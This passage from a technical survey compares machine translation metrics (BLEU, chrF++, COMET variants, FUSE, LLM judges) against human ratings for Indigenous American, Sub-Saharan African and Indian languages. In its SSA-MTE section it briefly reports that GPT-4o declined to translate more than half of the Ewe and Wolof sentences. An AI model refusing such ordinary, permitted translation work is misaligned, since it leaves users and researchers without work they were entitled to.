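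The organisers also cite the Swiss German study by Aepli and colleagues as evidence that chrF beats BLEU where spelling is not standardised. But in that study, chrF did worse than BLEU on single sentences, which is what this competition tested.

### How much 200 sentences can establish

The confidence intervals in the table come from Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose error is roughly the same size for any r:

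z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For BLEU in Nahuatl, the correlation is 0.354, with a 95 percent range of 0.23 to 0.47 based on 200 sentences. For chrF++, the correlation is 0.678 and the range is 0.60 to 0.75. These ranges come from Fisher's formula, which converts the correlation r to a value z, adds and subtracts a margin, and converts both ends back to correlations. The margin is 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of sentences, or about 0.14 for 200 sentences. The formula is for Pearson correlations and gives slightly too narrow a range for Spearman, but the correction moves the ends by only about 0.01.

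The two metrics' ranges for Nahuatl are far apart, so chance in the choice of sentences can't explain chrF++'s lead there. The same is true of Guarani, though the gap is narrower. In Bribri the metrics nearly tie, at 0.4518 and 0.4517, but 200 sentences are too few to show that they are equally good, and one could be ahead by about 0.1. The range for chrF++ in Bribri lies entirely below its ranges for the other two languages, so it ranks translations less well in Bribri.

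### FUSE and Tekio

The winning metric was FUSE, which Raja and Vats (2025) describe in *FUSE*. It compares the translation with the reference in four ways:

- **Spelling:** how few letters someone would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to turn one text into the other.
- **Sound:** how similar the texts are after conversion to Metaphone and Soundex, two codes that group letters by pronunciation.
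- **Meaning:** how close their vectors are in LaBSE, a sentence encoder trained on more than 100 languages to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors.
- **Words in any order:** how similar the texts are after sorting their words.

FUSE then learns from the 100 rated sentences how to combine these four numbers. A ridge regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, predicts the rating for meaning. A random forest, which averages many small decision trees, predicts the rating for fluency. The final score is 60 percent of the meaning prediction plus 40 percent of the fluency prediction.

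Metaphone and Soundex are based on English pronunciation, so they are a strange choice for Bribri. They may still help because they treat many spelling variants as the same.

Raja and Vats also entered simpler versions. One combines letter triples with Metaphone codes in fixed proportions and uses no encoder or ratings. Another uses all four comparisons with weights set by hand.

The Tekio entries come from *Machine Translation Metrics for Indigenous Languages Using Fine-tuned Semantic Embeddings*, by Krasner, Vasselli and colleagues (2025). They first fine-tuned LaBSE on Spanish sentences and their translations into 13 indigenous languages. Training moved each translation's vector towards that of its Spanish original and away from those of other Spanish sentences. The Spanish vectors stayed fixed, which preserved the results of LaBSE's earlier training. Training on all the languages together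 worked better than training on each one separately.

Krasner and colleagues used the new encoder in two kinds of metric, YiSi and COMET. For YiSi, they used the rated sentences only to choose which three encoder layers to take the vectors from. They trained COMET on the ratings for all three languages together, about 300 sentences.

Each cell in the table gives the Spearman correlation first and the Pearson correlation second.

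| Metric | Guarani | Bribri | Nahuatl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.35 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
| chrF++ | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.52 |
| Letter triples and sound | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
| Four comparisons, weights set by hand | 0.66 / 0.70 | 0.48 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.64 |
| FUSE | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
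| Tekio with YiSi | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Tekio with COMET | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.63 |
| LexiLogic (no published description) | 0.68 / 0.65 | 0.50 / 0.38 | 0.67 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.53 |

Fitting FUSE to a hundred ratings per language added little. Its average Pearson correlation is 0.15 higher than that of chrF++, but the version with hand-set weights was already 0.12 higher. Raja and Vats also entered a version with weights from ordinary linear regression. It matched the hand-weighted version to four decimal places in every language, so the regression probably did not change the weights.

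FUSE also badly overfitted its training data, the 100 development sentences per language. Its average correlations on those sentences were 0.80 (Spearman) and 0.85 (Pearson), but they fell to 0.60 and 0.67 on the test sentences. The hand-weighted version, which involved no fitting, fell only from 0.62 to 0.59 and from 0.66 to 0.64. Raja and Vats take the test results as a sign that FUSE generalises well. It did win, but its development scores greatly overstated how well it would do on new sentences.

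COMET, a larger model, had the same problem. Trained on about 300 ratings, it ranked translations less well than chrF++ did in Guarani and Nahuatl. Krasner and colleagues got better results by using the ratings only to choose layers for YiSi. Because they worried that choosing layers separately for each language would overfit, they also entered a version that used the same three layers for every language. On the test sentences, choosing separately gave a higher Spearman correlation in Nahuatl (0.67 against 0.61) and made almost no difference in the other languages.

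### Better spacing, nearly the same ranking

De Gibert and colleagues conclude that neural methods far outperform metrics based on matching text, which is true of Pearson correlation but not of Spearman. They used Pearson to pick the winner because they find a metric easier to interpret when it rises in a straight line with the ratings. On Spearman, Tekio with YiSi had the best average, 0.630 against 0.601 for chrF++. This lead could be chance, because with 600 test sentences in all, each average has a margin of error of about 0.05. The letter triples and sound codes, which use no neural network, would have come second at 0.628, and FUSE would have come sixth.

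Pearson also reflects spacing, so it can rise while the order of the translations stays the same. If two sets of scores both follow bell curves, a Spearman correlation ρ corresponds to a Pearson correlation of

r = 2 × sin(π × ρ / 6)

By this formula, changing the spacing of chrF++ scores without changing their order could raise the metric's Pearson correlation to about 0.69 in Guarani, 0.47 in Bribri and 0.70 in Nahuatl, an average of 0.62. These estimates are rough because ratings from 1 to 5 do not follow a bell curve, but they suggest that about two thirds of FUSE's lead over chrF++ comes from how the scores are spaced. In Nahuatl, the rescaled chrF++ would beat FUSE. Bribri is the exception, because FUSE and Tekio also rank the translations better there.

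For choosing the better of two translations, the gain is small. Under the same assumption, BLEU would rank about 65 percent of pairs correctly on average, chrF++ 71 percent and the best Tekio metric 72 percent. Switching from BLEU to chrF++ takes no extra work and brings most of the improvement. This competition gives no reason to use more than chrF++ for Guarani and Nahuatl. Tekio's encoder does seem worth the extra work for Bribri, and Krasner and colleagues trained it on only about 7,500 Bribri sentence pairs.

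The spacing between scores matters to a team that sends every translation below a certain score to a human editor, because the score needs to mean roughly the same thing throughout its range. Spacing can also affect comparisons between systems, since a few very high scores can pull up a system's average. The competition did not test how well the metrics rank whole systems.

### How the organisers chose the sentences

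De Gibert and colleagues wanted translations of varied quality, so they used chrF++ to select some of the best and worst. They chose most of the translations at random and expect the bias to be negligible. Any bias would favour chrF++, because it can more easily rank translations whose chrF++ scores differ widely. If the selection widened the spread of chrF++ scores by 30 percent, a correlation of 0.58 in a random sample would rise to 0.68. Even 0.58 is well above the top of BLEU's range in Nahuatl, so chrF++ would probably still lead there. In Bribri, chrF++ only tied with BLEU despite this advantage.

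The organisers also included some of the human references among the translations to rate, but do not say how many. If they scored these against the same references, this could have raised every metric's correlation with the human ratings. Suppose one sentence in ten was a reference, and raters gave references two points more on average than machine translations, whose ratings had a standard deviation of one point. A metric that only recognised exact copies of the reference would then have a Pearson correlation of 0.51, close to chrF++'s actual average. The correlations may therefore overstate how well the metrics would do on machine output alone. The comparison between metrics is more reliable, because they all had the same advantage.

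FUSE won partly because the ranking gave meaning and fluency equal weight. Its average Pearson correlation for meaning was almost the same as that of Tekio with YiSi (0.643 and 0.645), but its correlation for fluency was higher (0.615 and 0.578). Both metrics improved on chrF++, which had 0.535 for meaning and 0.442 for fluency, by more in fluency than in meaning. Someone who cares mainly about meaning would therefore gain less from either metric than the combined figures suggest. The organisers report no measure of agreement between raters, so it is unclear how much better a metric could do.

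### Captions in 2026

In 2026, AmericasNLP set a new task, captioning photographs of indigenous cultures in Bribri, Guarani, Yucatec Maya, Wixárika and a variety of Nahuatl, and did not repeat the metrics competition. Eight teams entered 27 systems (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning*). chrF++ had more influence than in a translation test because only the five systems with the highest chrF++ scores in each language went to human judges.

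The judges gave each caption a single score from 1 to 5 for both language and accuracy. The rating guide from AmericasNLP (2026) explains the scale with five Spanish captions for a photograph of a bullfighter, along with a reference. From the best caption to the worst, 86, 38, 31, 18 and 20 percent of the words also occur in the reference. Word matching therefore puts the captions in nearly the right order, but the gaps between its scores are badly wrong. The share of matching words falls by 48 percentage points between the captions rated 5 and 4, although the second caption is correct and only differs in using "man" and "cloth" where the reference has bullfighting terms. The caption rated 1 consists mostly of invented words, yet it scores slightly higher than the one rated 2.

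*Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall winning system, which wrote a Spanish caption and then translated it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its Bribri captions initially scored 11.5 chrF++ on the 50 development images. The team then noticed that its output and the references stored accented letters in different Unicode forms. Converting the output to the references' form raised the score to 17.0. *Team Gators Wins the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task* (Dhawan, 2026) describes the difference as points "lost entirely to a file encoding artifact". A team that missed the problem could have lost its place among the five finalists.

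The team finished second in every language and won on total points. Human judges ranked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, first for Maya. In *From Machine Translation to Image Captioning*, Lara and Raval (2026) report that they entered the model without giving it any example captions. Bui and colleagues found that the best systems' captions were understandable but lacked detail and, above all, cultural knowledge.

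The encoding problem may also have affected the 2025 results. If some of the rated Bribri translations stored their accents differently from the references, chrF++ would have scored them lower for a difference no rater could see. There is a small hint of this in the results for letter triples and sound codes, which matched chrF++ at ranking in Guarani and Nahuatl but did better in Bribri, 0.54 against 0.45. Sound codes ignore most vowels, where Bribri's tone marks are written. De Gibert and colleagues do not mention checking the encoding. Converting the 200 Bribri translations and their references to the same form and rescoring them would show whether it mattered.

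## Translation into Sub-Saharan African languages

COMET-22's training ratings included no African languages, and its encoder covers only a few sub-Saharan ones. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers adapted encoders to more of these languages, collected tens of thousands of human ratings and trained new versions of COMET. They also scored the same translations with BLEU and chrF++, so their results show what each step added and where a trained metric did worse than BLEU.

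### A better encoder without African ratings

Wang and colleagues tested the metrics on AfriMTE, their set of rated translations. COMET-22's Spearman correlation with the adequacy ratings of single sentences averaged 0.328 across languages, against 0.277 for chrF++ and 0.237 for BLEU. COMET-22 correlated much better than BLEU for Swahili (0.738 against 0.481) and Somali (0.474 against 0.161), but worse for Kikuyu (0.202 against 0.273), Luo (0.062 against 0.182) and Twi (0.096 against 0.204).

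XLM-R, the encoder in COMET-22, covers Swahili and Somali but not the other three. The test sets have only about 100 to 200 sentences per language, so any one of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. COMET-22 also fell slightly behind BLEU for isiXhosa, which XLM-R does cover. However, the median isiXhosa translation was rated a perfect 100, which left little difference in quality for any metric to detect.

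Wang and colleagues then trained AfriCOMET on the same WMT ratings, but replaced XLM-R with AfroXLM-R, a version adapted to 17 African languages. This raised the average correlation from 0.344 to 0.406, with the largest gain in Igbo, from 0.413 to 0.592. A second version reached 0.441 by averaging three predictions, one from the source and the output, one from the output and the reference, and one from all three texts.

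Twi was not among the 17 languages, and AfriCOMET did no better on it than before. BLEU had the highest correlation of any metric for Twi, but that correlation, 0.204, is too low to be useful.

Adding African ratings to AfriCOMET's training data did not help at first. An existing set covered 46 African language pairs but only 99 source sentences, with one rater per translation. Including it raised the metric's Pearson correlation but lowered its Spearman correlation.

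### Collecting 63,000 ratings

*SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set, SSA-MTE. It has over 63,000 ratings of translations from English into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kikuyu, Kinyarwanda, Luo, Twi, Yorùbá and Zulu, from French into Ewe, Lingala and Wolof, and from Portuguese into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique.

For the English and French pairs, the researchers took 1,500 sentences from 200 articles about Africa on the news site Global Voices. Professional translators wrote the reference translations from scratch. The rated translations came from six systems: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5, Google Translate and two small open models from Meta, NLLB-200 and M2M-100. Some languages had translations from only five systems. For example, Google Translate did not offer Kikuyu, and GPT-4o declined to translate more than half of the sentences into Ewe and Wolof.

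Two native speakers per language rated adequacy from 0 to 100, using the same method as AfriMTE. Each rated 3,300 translations, but only 300 were the same for both, so most translations have a single rating. On the shared translations, the Spearman correlation between the two raters' scores ranged from 0.776 for Kikuyu to 0.107 for Zulu.

Li and colleagues kept Zulu, Igbo and Lingala out of the test set because agreement between raters was low. Careful raters can still disagree. The Zulu translations were generally good, and two people will agree less about how to rank translations that are all nearly right. Leaving these languages out makes the test results more reliable, but it also removes some of the languages that would have been hardest for metrics to evaluate.

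For Zulu and Igbo, the training data includes only one rater's scores, chosen because they agreed more closely with a version of AfriCOMET trained on eight of the other languages. This choice could pass on some of AfriCOMET's mistakes to the new metric, but it doesn't affect the test ratings.

The work was cheap by machine learning standards. Each rater earned about $590 for 3,300 ratings, or 18 cents per rating, and the references cost $700 per language. Ratings and references together cost about $1,900 per language, not counting recruitment, software or the researchers' time. A team that already has references and only wants to know which metric works in its language needs far fewer ratings. At the same rate, 1,200 would cost about $215.

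### A trained metric below BLEU

Li and colleagues trained SSA-COMET on the new ratings and WMT's. Its encoder, AfroXLMR-76L, was trained on plain text in 76 languages widely spoken in Africa. The table gives Spearman correlations with the ratings of single sentences, for about 1,200 translations per language (930 for Emakhuwa). The second column gives the correlation between the two raters. The prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, included five rated examples.

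| Language | Raters | BLEU | chrF++ | COMET-22 | MetricX-24 | SSA-COMET | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.653 | 0.352 | 0.441 | 0.548 | 0.659 | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| Hausa | 0.476 | 0.312 | 0.402 | 0.405 | 0.495 | 0.502 | 0.471 |
| Kikuyu | 0.776 | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.263 | 0.622 | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.513 | 0.392 | 0.459 | 0.335 | 0.620 | 0.602 | 0.528 |
| Luo | 0.724 | 0.465 | 0.612 | 0.361 | 0.543 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
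| Twi | 0.772 | 0.364 | 0.502 | 0.328 | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.710 |
| Yorùbá | 0.520 | 0.382 | 0.436 | 0.349 | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.524 |
| Ewe | 0.612 | 0.311 | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.581 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| Wolof | 0.648 | 0.476 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.560 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| Emakhuwa | 0.580 | 0.181 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.378 | 0.327 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.374 | 0.486 | 0.342 | 0.555 | 0.626 | 0.625 |

COMET-22 did worse on average than BLEU, which is two decades older and isn't trained on any language. This is mostly because XLM-R, the model underlying COMET-22, doesn't cover most of the languages tested. COMET-22 clearly beat BLEU in Amharic and Hausa, the two languages XLM-R covers. In the other eight, COMET-22 averaged 0.309 and BLEU averaged 0.385. The gap was widest for Kikuyu and Wolof.

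Those two languages also had some of the worst translations. Telling a very bad translation from a decent one is easier than ranking several decent ones, and BLEU had its two highest correlations in those languages. COMET-22 failed at this easier task too. A researcher who switched from BLEU to COMET-22 for Kikuyu because COMET usually agrees better with people would have got a much worse metric.

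The trained metric MetricX-24 did not break down in this way. It beat BLEU in all ten languages, although mT5, the model it builds on, covers only three of them (Amharic, Hausa and Yorùbá). It did worse than chrF++ in Luo, Wolof and Emakhuwa. As with COMET on Inuktitut, missing coverage is a reason to suspect that a metric may do badly, but it doesn't always do so.

AfriCOMET with the 76-language encoder averaged 0.538 without the new ratings and 0.626 with them. Training on the new ratings alone gave 0.586, so about 50,000 ratings in the relevant languages helped more than WMT's much larger collection in other languages.

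If the scores are normally distributed, BLEU's average corresponds to putting about 63 percent of pairs of translations in the right order, chrF++'s to 67 percent and SSA-COMET's to 72 percent. SSA-COMET agreed with a rater about as closely as the second rater did, but it could still improve, since both raters' scores contain errors. By the square-root rule from the first section, a metric that measured true quality perfectly would average about 0.79. This limit is about 0.69 for Hausa and 0.88 for Kikuyu, which explains part of the gap between SSA-COMET's 0.502 for Hausa and its 0.765 for Kikuyu.

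### Emakhuwa

Even AfroXLMR-76L doesn't cover Emakhuwa, and SSA-MTE has no Emakhuwa training data. SSA-COMET's correlation for the language was 0.327, well below chrF++'s 0.414. Li and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, which is plausible, but the lack of Emakhuwa ratings in training may also have contributed. BLEU's correlation was only 0.181, its lowest in any of the ten languages. The two overlap metrics, BLEU and chrF++, were also far apart for Guarani and Nahuatl, which build long words as Emakhuwa does.

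Among models that saw the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.487. It could have done this without understanding either text, by comparing the output with the reference letter by letter, as chrF++ does. But it did almost as well without the reference (0.481), and Claude 3.7 reached 0.498 that way, so both models must have learned some Emakhuwa from their training text.

### The ratings that Li and colleagues removed

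Li and colleagues cleaned the data before splitting it into training and test sets. They dropped scores below 80 where the rater had marked no error. They also dropped translations with a human score in the top 20 percent and a chrF score in the bottom 20 percent, or the reverse.

The second rule removes some careless ratings, but it also removes chrF's worst mistakes, such as its scores for a correct translation worded differently from the reference, or for a wrong one that shares most of the reference's letters. An evaluation of chrF should include those cases, and removing them makes chrF look more accurate than it is. BLEU also looks better, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

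As a rough estimate, if human and chrF scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.44, the rule would remove about 2 percent of the translations and raise the correlation to about 0.49. If BLEU has a correlation of 0.75 with chrF, its agreement with the raters would rise by 0.03 to 0.04, while a learned metric would gain only about 0.01. The 2 percent figure is at least consistent with the published totals, which show that all the filters together removed about 6 percent of the ratings in the nine languages with both training and test data.

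On these estimates, BLEU's average lead over COMET-22 (0.374 against 0.342) nearly disappears. Its lead in the eight languages outside XLM-R shrinks from 0.076 to about 0.05, most of it from Kikuyu, Wolof and Luo. The lead of chrF++ over COMET-22 is much too large for the filter to explain. SSA-COMET's lead over chrF++ is probably larger than the table shows. Rescoring the metrics with the removed translations included would measure these effects directly.

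### A smaller gain on other text

SSA-COMET's training and test sentences come from different articles on the same news site. The same systems translated both sets, and the same two raters scored both sets in each language. A metric can learn patterns specific to the site, systems and raters, so Li and colleagues also tested SSA-COMET on AfriMTE, which has Wikipedia sentences and different raters.

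The SSA-COMET paper concludes that its metric outperforms every version of AfriCOMET on this test set. The average Pearson correlation rose from 0.543 to 0.589, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.505 to 0.507. In the six languages for which SSA-COMET had new training ratings (Hausa, Igbo, Kikuyu, Luo, Twi and Yorùbá), the average Spearman correlation rose from 0.486 to 0.487. On news, the new ratings had raised the Spearman correlation by 0.088.

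In the most striking case, Twi, SSA-COMET's correlation was 0.700 on the news test but only 0.194 on AfriMTE, where BLEU had scored 0.204. The AfriMTE set is small and has only one system per language, so any metric can be expected to show lower correlations on it. Still, the results give little reason to think SSA-COMET ranks translations of health leaflets or school books better than AfriCOMET does. A team working on such texts would need some ratings of its own to find out.

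### Language models as judges

An LLM judge doesn't need training on thousands of ratings, and in SSA-MTE the best one matched a metric that had been trained this way. The judges' performance depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Each prompt contained the human raters' scoring instructions, followed by five translations with their human scores, ranging in quality from worst to best. The table shows the average Spearman correlation over the ten languages, with the reference provided.

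| Judge | Five examples | No examples | Five examples, listing errors first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.625 | – | 0.590 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.583 | 0.470 | 0.577 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.544 | 0.468 | 0.508 |
| Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) | 0.513 | 0.325 | 0.484 |
| GPT-4o | 0.506 | – | 0.335 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.498 | – | 0.332 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 0.453 | – | 0.342 |

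Without examples, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse than chrF++, and Llama 4 did worse than BLEU. Five examples improved results by 0.08 to 0.19, probably by showing the model what a score of 30 or 80 means to these raters. Five ratings cost about a dollar, but finding examples at every quality level requires rating more than five translations.

Every model used as a judge did worse when asked to list a translation's errors before scoring it. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores dropped below BLEU's. This is surprising, since the human raters also listed errors before scoring. The models may be listing errors that aren't there and then lowering their scores to match.

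LLM judges have an advantage when there are no reference translations. Without references, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell only from 0.625 to 0.603, while MetricX-24's fell from 0.555 to 0.447. BLEU and chrF++ can't run without references. However, LLM judges cost more and take much longer per sentence than SSA-COMET, which scored a whole language's test set in under two minutes.

LLM judges have improved greatly since the first tests. Wang and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AfriMTE. Without references, it failed to return a usable score for 26 percent of the Kikuyu translations, and its correlation for Luo was −0.044. The models in the table are no longer current either, so their results probably underestimate what an LLM judge can now do in these languages.

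### The same data at WMT 2025

WMT used the SSA-MTE test set to check the metrics entered in its 2025 competition, with Portuguese to Nyanja as an eleventh language pair. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the average correlations over 12,768 translations.

| Metric | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| SSA-COMET | 0.630 | 0.688 |
| AfriCOMET, 76-language encoder | 0.552 | 0.599 |
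| chrF | 0.506 | 0.532 |
| MetricX-25, version using references | 0.490 | 0.550 |
| MetricX-25, main entry | 0.467 | 0.530 |
| YiSi | 0.460 | 0.493 |
| spBLEU | 0.434 | 0.395 |
| BLEU | 0.389 | 0.336 |
| COMET-22 | 0.363 | 0.405 |

chrF had a higher Spearman correlation than every metric that teams had entered, including MetricX-25, which Google built on a language model with 12 billion parameters. But its lead over MetricX-25 was about 0.04, which is about as much as chrF would have gained from the removal of awkward cases, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. Even a tie is a poor result for a large trained metric, because chrF only counts matching letters.

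MetricX-25 also seems to perform worse than its predecessor, MetricX-24, which averaged 0.555 on the first ten language pairs. The eleventh pair, with Nyanja, can't explain the drop, because Nyanja was the easiest language for the metrics as a group. For MetricX-25, Google replaced mT5 with its newer Gemma 3 model, which may suit these languages less well. An upgrade that improves a metric for German or Chinese can make it worse for Luo, so a team comparing its scores over several years should use one version.

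Splitting words into pieces, as spBLEU does, raised the Spearman correlation by 0.045 over BLEU's, but it remained well below chrF's. In both years' versions of this test, the best overlap metric was chrF or chrF++.

### Bhojpuri and Maasai

The main WMT competition in 2025 covered 32 language pairs, and people rated translations in 16 of them. Two of those 16 were from English into the low-resource languages Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate. For most languages they combined scores from two LLM judges and three trained metrics. For Bhojpuri and Maasai they used chrF++ alone, because good references were available and nobody had established that the other scores worked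 in these languages.

The organizers used chrF++ to choose which systems received human evaluation, although they acknowledged that chrF++, like BLEU, has often correlated poorly with human judgement. A system that ranked too low on chrF++ to be evaluated by humans kept its automatic rank as its official result.

In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) later compared 48 metrics with the human ratings. For whole systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which is higher when a metric orders pairs of systems as people do and with similar confidence. Random ordering scores about 0.5. For single passages, they used the share of translation pairs that a metric ordered correctly, counting ties. WMT collected two sets of ratings, and the table gives results for both where they matter.

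| Metric | Bhojpuri, systems | Bhojpuri, passages | Maasai, systems (first ratings) | Maasai, systems (second ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.872 | 0.644 | – | – |
| chrF | 0.847 | 0.665 | – | – |
| COMET-22 | 0.712 | 0.611 | – | – |
| MetricX-25 | 0.647 | 0.552 | 0.437 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.777 | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.695 |
| Claude 4 | 0.774 | 0.348 | 0.622 | 0.702 |
| GEMBA-v2 (prompts a small GPT-4.1) | 0.720 | 0.593 | 0.682 | 0.558 |
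| Trained model that sees only the source | 0.482 | 0.141 | 0.546 | 0.547 |

For Bhojpuri, BLEU ranked systems better than any trained metric or LLM judge, and it scored even higher, 0.913, against the second set of ratings. The decision to rank Bhojpuri systems by chrF++ therefore looks sound. BLEU may have done well partly because some systems failed in an unusual way, producing a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri. Text in the wrong language shares few words with the reference, so overlap metrics give it a low score, whereas a trained metric may still score it highly if the meaning is right.

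BLEU was much less reliable at identifying individual passages that raters had scored below 10 out of 100. Its F1 score on this task was 39 percent, compared with 30 percent for COMET-22, 61 percent for Claude 4 and 78 percent for the second set of human ratings.

The comparison has no figures for BLEU or chrF because the Maasai references arrived too late. It tested other metrics against two sets of Maasai ratings. MetricX-25 did worse than a model that never saw the translation on the first set, and no better on the second. Most of the other trained metrics also did worse than that model on the first set, but most beat it on the second. Claude 4 and GPT-4.1 were somewhat better than chance on both sets. GEMBA-v2 ranked first on one set but was barely above chance on the other, so a single set of Maasai ratings is weak evidence of a metric's quality.

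On single Maasai passages, most metrics had the same accuracy, 0.489, which is evidently the score for calling every pair a tie. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 did better, at 0.543 and 0.555. Against the second ratings, every metric scored 0.673, no better than calling every pair a tie.

Overlap metrics did unexpectedly well beyond these two languages. Averaged over the 14 pairs with references, chrF (0.789) and BLEU (0.770) scored higher at the system level than MetricX-25 (0.711) and COMET-22 (0.709), though GPT-4.1 scored highest (0.849). On single passages, chrF (0.554) and BLEU (0.543) were ahead of GPT-4.1 (0.489) as well.

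Some of COMET-22's deficit came from the systems it scored, because developers increasingly tune translation systems to score well on trained metrics, which then overrate them. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22 rose to 0.770 and chrF stayed at 0.786. The passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years, and COMET was trained on single sentences. The system-level accuracy of overlap metrics was about 0.15 lower in the languages with poor references than in those with good ones, so BLEU's result for Bhojpuri depends on the quality of the translators WMT hired.

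## Translation and summaries in Indian languages

### Five larger languages

Much of what researchers know about metrics for Indian languages comes from AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. For *IndicMT Eval*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) collected 7,000 ratings of translations from English into Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil. Seven systems each translated the same 200 sentences from the FLORES-101 test set, giving 1,400 translations per language. Raters marked at most five errors in each translation, and its score was 25 minus a penalty for each error based on type and severity.

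Getting consistent ratings took several attempts. Crowd workers who gave only an overall score disagreed too much, and those who could see the reference translation overlooked errors. Asking crowd workers to mark errors didn't help either, even when they discussed their disagreements. Sai and colleagues finally hired language experts with translation experience. On 200 translations per language, the Kendall correlation between two experts' scores ranged from 0.52 in Marathi to 0.61 in Malayalam.

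The table gives Pearson correlations with the ratings of single translations. The last column is the average Kendall coefficient.

| Metric | Gujarati | Hindi | Marathi | Malayalam | Tamil | Average | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.293 | 0.255 | 0.164 | 0.274 | 0.244 | 0.246 | 0.205 |
| chrF++ | 0.408 | 0.299 | 0.260 | 0.411 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.250 |
| BERTScore, multilingual BERT | 0.448 | 0.337 | 0.301 | 0.462 | 0.413 | 0.392 | 0.274 |
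| BLEURT-20 | 0.509 | 0.296 | 0.409 | 0.496 | 0.491 | 0.440 | 0.344 |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.426 | 0.531 | 0.529 | 0.525 | 0.386 |
| COMET, trained on MQM scores | 0.465 | 0.529 | 0.686 | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.557 | 0.402 |

chrF++ beat BLEU in all five languages, and COMET beat both by a wide margin. The Kendall coefficients mean that BLEU put roughly 60 percent of pairs of translations in the right order, chrF++ 62 percent and the better COMET model 70 percent. Two experts agreed on about 78 percent. These are favourable conditions for COMET, because its encoder, XLM-R, covers all five languages.

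Long word sequences made BLEU worse, as they did in Popović's experiments. A version of BLEU that counts only single words had an average correlation of 0.314. Adding longer sequences lowered it step by step, to 0.184 with sequences of up to four words. The standard sacreBLEU program did better than that (0.246), probably because it smooths the zeros that four-word sequences often produce in single sentences.

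A Pearson coefficient can be misleading when whole systems are compared. In Marathi, BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.912 with the average human scores of the seven systems, but its Kendall coefficient was only 0.143. Seven systems make 21 pairs, so BLEU ranked 12 pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly. chrF++ had almost the same Pearson correlation, 0.900, but ranked 15 pairs correctly. Very bad output probably raised both Pearson coefficients. mBART had the lowest average score, and its Gujarati output was so garbled that the raters didn't score it.

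### Languages without training ratings

Two years later, the group studied languages that had no ratings to train metrics on. In *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?*, Singh, Sai and colleagues (2024) had experts mark errors in 250 translations from English into each of Assamese, Maithili, Kannada and Punjabi. The translations came from five strong systems. The correlation between two raters' scores was 0.65 to 0.70, after the researchers replaced one Punjabi rater whose scores agreed poorly with the other's.

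They also trained new metrics on 5,000 ratings from the five languages in the earlier study. One was an existing COMET model trained further on these ratings. Another replaced XLM-R with IndicBERT, an encoder trained on text in 23 Indian languages, including all four in the test. The table gives Pearson correlations for single translations.

| Metric | Assamese | Maithili | Kannada | Punjabi | Average |
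|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.104 | 0.265 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| chrF++ | 0.254 | 0.366 | 0.228 | 0.255 | 0.276 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.185 | 0.440 | 0.488 | 0.352 | 0.366 |
| COMET, trained on direct assessments | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.390 | 0.358 | 0.328 |
| COMET-Kiwi-XL (uses no reference) | 0.480 | 0.338 | 0.486 | 0.352 | 0.414 |
| COMET with ratings from related languages | 0.348 | 0.300 | 0.511 | 0.361 | 0.380 |
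| The same ratings with IndicBERT | 0.396 | 0.552 | 0.528 | 0.353 | 0.457 |

BLEU was again behind chrF++ in every language, and with an average of 0.170 it is close to useless for single sentences. Noisy ratings can't explain such low figures, since a perfect metric could have reached about 0.8 against one of these raters. The choice of systems may be part of the reason, because all five were good and decent translations are hard to rank.

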